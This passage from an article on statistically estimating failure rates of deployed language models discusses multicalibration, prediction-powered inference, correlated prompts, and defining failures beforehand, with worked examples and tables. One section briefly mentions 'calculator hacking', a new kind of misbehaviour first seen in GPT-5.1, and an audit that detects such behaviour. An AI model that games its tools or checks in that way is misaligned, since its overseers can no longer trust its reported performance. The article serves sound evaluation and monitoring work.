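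*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for this kind of shift. Ordinary calibration makes predicted probabilities match actual rates on average. *Multicalibration* also makes them match within groups of inputs, such as short and long answers. The average prediction then stays correct when the sizes of those groups change.

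In a simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate had almost none. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when estimating employment across US states and when using an LLM to classify political texts from four countries. It can't correct for a difference that the calibration data doesn't cover, and with only 200 labels an evaluator could calibrate very few groups.

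Measuring the errors on the current pool is usually safer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast the Rogan–Gladen approach with prediction-powered inference in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. If the human labels for prediction-powered inference come from a random sample of the current pool, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that old error rates still apply. Those labels must be correct, so a second reviewer should recheck a random selection of them without seeing the first verdict.

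Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and tracks its LLM labeller's error rates over time. Dobi and colleagues found that labelling quality and changes in topic often affect the daily figures more than sampling error does. In those cases, they say, a larger sample doesn't make the figures more trustworthy.

### The prompts are independent

Related prompts make intervals less reliable, mainly intervals for the failure rate on future traffic. Such prompts are common in logs. For example, a mistake early in a conversation can lead to more mistakes later.

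Suppose the evaluator labels all five responses in each of 40 conversations. If the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.3, the variance is

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

times as large as for 200 independent responses. The standard error rises from 1.54 to 2.29 points, so the 200 labels are worth about 91 independent ones. An evaluator who used the ordinary formula would get a 95% interval with a coverage of only about 81%.

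The solution is to treat the conversation as the unit: draw whole conversations at random and compute the error from the differences between them. If conversation j has m_j responses, of which x_j fail, the estimated rate p̂ is the total number of failures divided by the total number of responses. For k conversations, its standard error is approximately

√( k/(k − 1) × the sum of (x_j − p̂ m_j)² ) / the sum of m_j

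Labelling whole conversations is less wasteful than the figure of 91 suggests, because a reviewer has to read the earlier turns anyway to judge a later one. An evaluator who can label only one response per conversation can pick it at random, but must weight it by the number of responses in that conversation. Otherwise, responses in short conversations count for too much.

The evaluator should also decide whether to weight every response equally or every conversation equally. Suppose 80% of conversations have 2 responses that each fail 2% of the time, and the other 20% have 12 responses that each fail 10% of the time. The failure rate over all responses is 6.8%, but the average of the conversations' failure rates is 3.6%.

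Removing duplicate prompts changes the quantity being estimated, because duplicates are part of the traffic. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, for example, 3% of conversations consisted of a single greeting. If 300 of the 10,000 prompts were greetings that never caused a failure, deleting them would raise the failure rate from 5% to 5.15%. Keeping them as a separate stratum is better.

Related prompts also make a risk score look better than it is if some are used to train the score and others to test it. The AIRBench study avoided this by keeping prompts with the same intent together in either the training set or the test set. But it calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the 5,694 prompts individually, even though they came from only 314 groups, so the intervals may be too narrow.

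Results from successive days can also be correlated, and Dobi and colleagues warn that this increases the error of weekly averages. If the correlation between results one day apart were 0.5 and halved with each additional day between them, the variance of a seven-day average would be 2.4 times as large as the formula for independent days gives.

### The required signals are available

Some methods need data from inside the model. AcTracer uses hidden states and token confidences, which Huang and colleagues could get because all five of their models have public weights. Commercial APIs often return only text, without hidden states or token confidences.

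Logs can be just as limiting if nobody saved the probabilities when the model wrote a response. Generating another response won't recover them, because the new text may be different.

Token probabilities may not give a useful score even when they are available. When Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on questions about common misconceptions, its confidence in the first token was below 0.006 for every question. The standard deviation was about 0.0008, so an evaluator using this score would have had almost no way to tell one prompt from another. Averaging over all the tokens raised the standard deviation to 0.076.

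Surrogate answers, judge verdicts and text embeddings avoid these problems, because they need only the text of the prompts and responses.

A judge may also lack access to the target model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their WildChat test with the reasoning hidden from the judge, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. It is hard to tell from the final answer alone that a model had doubts it didn't mention. Before choosing a method, an evaluator should therefore run a few prompts through the actual system and check which signals it returns.

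### Failure is defined beforehand

Every label depends on a definition of failure, and changing the definition can change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 100 responses from each model to each of 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The ratio between their failure rates therefore depended on whether gibberish, failure to refuse, or both counted as failures.

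A deployed model can also fail in ways that nobody has defined yet. For example, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. If reviewers only check responses against a list of known failures, they will miss new kinds of failure, whichever prompts they label.

If reviewers do recognise new failures, their chance of finding one depends on which prompts they label. Suppose a new kind of failure affects 100 of the 9,000 prompts with low risk scores. The following table gives the chance that 200 labelled prompts include at least one of those 100.

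| Labels, high-risk / rest | Chance of finding the new failure |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 87% |
| 54 / 146 | 80% |
| 128 / 72 | 55% |
| 180 / 20 | 20% |

The mild tilt is nearly as good as random sampling at finding the new failure, but the strongest tilt usually misses it. A team that uses its labels mainly to find known problems could therefore miss new ones while appearing to test the model thoroughly.

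Before fixing their definitions, Williams and colleagues run an automated audit of the simulated responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They show that this audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. After release, they look again for kinds of misbehaviour that the definitions left out.

With 200 labels, the evaluator can more simply ask reviewers to describe anything else that seems wrong, even if it doesn't count as a failure under the current definition. If they find a new type of failure, the evaluator can reread the earlier responses and reuse the sample. The evaluator may need to update scores tuned to the old failures before the next round.

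### Which methods each assumption affects

The table shows how a false assumption can affect the estimated failure rate of a deployed model. "Less gain" means that the estimate is still right on average but the method saves fewer labels, or none. The second row applies when the labels are new but the scores are old, and the last row applies when reviewers recognise new failures. Surrogate predictions and old bucket rates are examples of estimates without correction.

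| Assumption | Random sampling | Reweighting or strata | Random labels plus a judge | Estimates without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool matches traffic | Bias | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| Model stays the same | No effect | Less gain | Less gain | Bias |
| One response settles a prompt | No effect on overall rate | Less gain if the score uses only the prompt | No effect on overall rate | No effect on overall rate |
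| Labels are right | Bias | Bias, with larger jumps | Bias | Bias |
| Prompts are independent | Interval too narrow | Interval too narrow | Interval too narrow | Interval too narrow, if any |
| Internal signals are available | Not needed | Needed by some; text can replace them | Not needed if the judge reads text | Needed by some; text can replace them |
| Failures are of known kinds | No effect | Less gain | Less gain | Bias |
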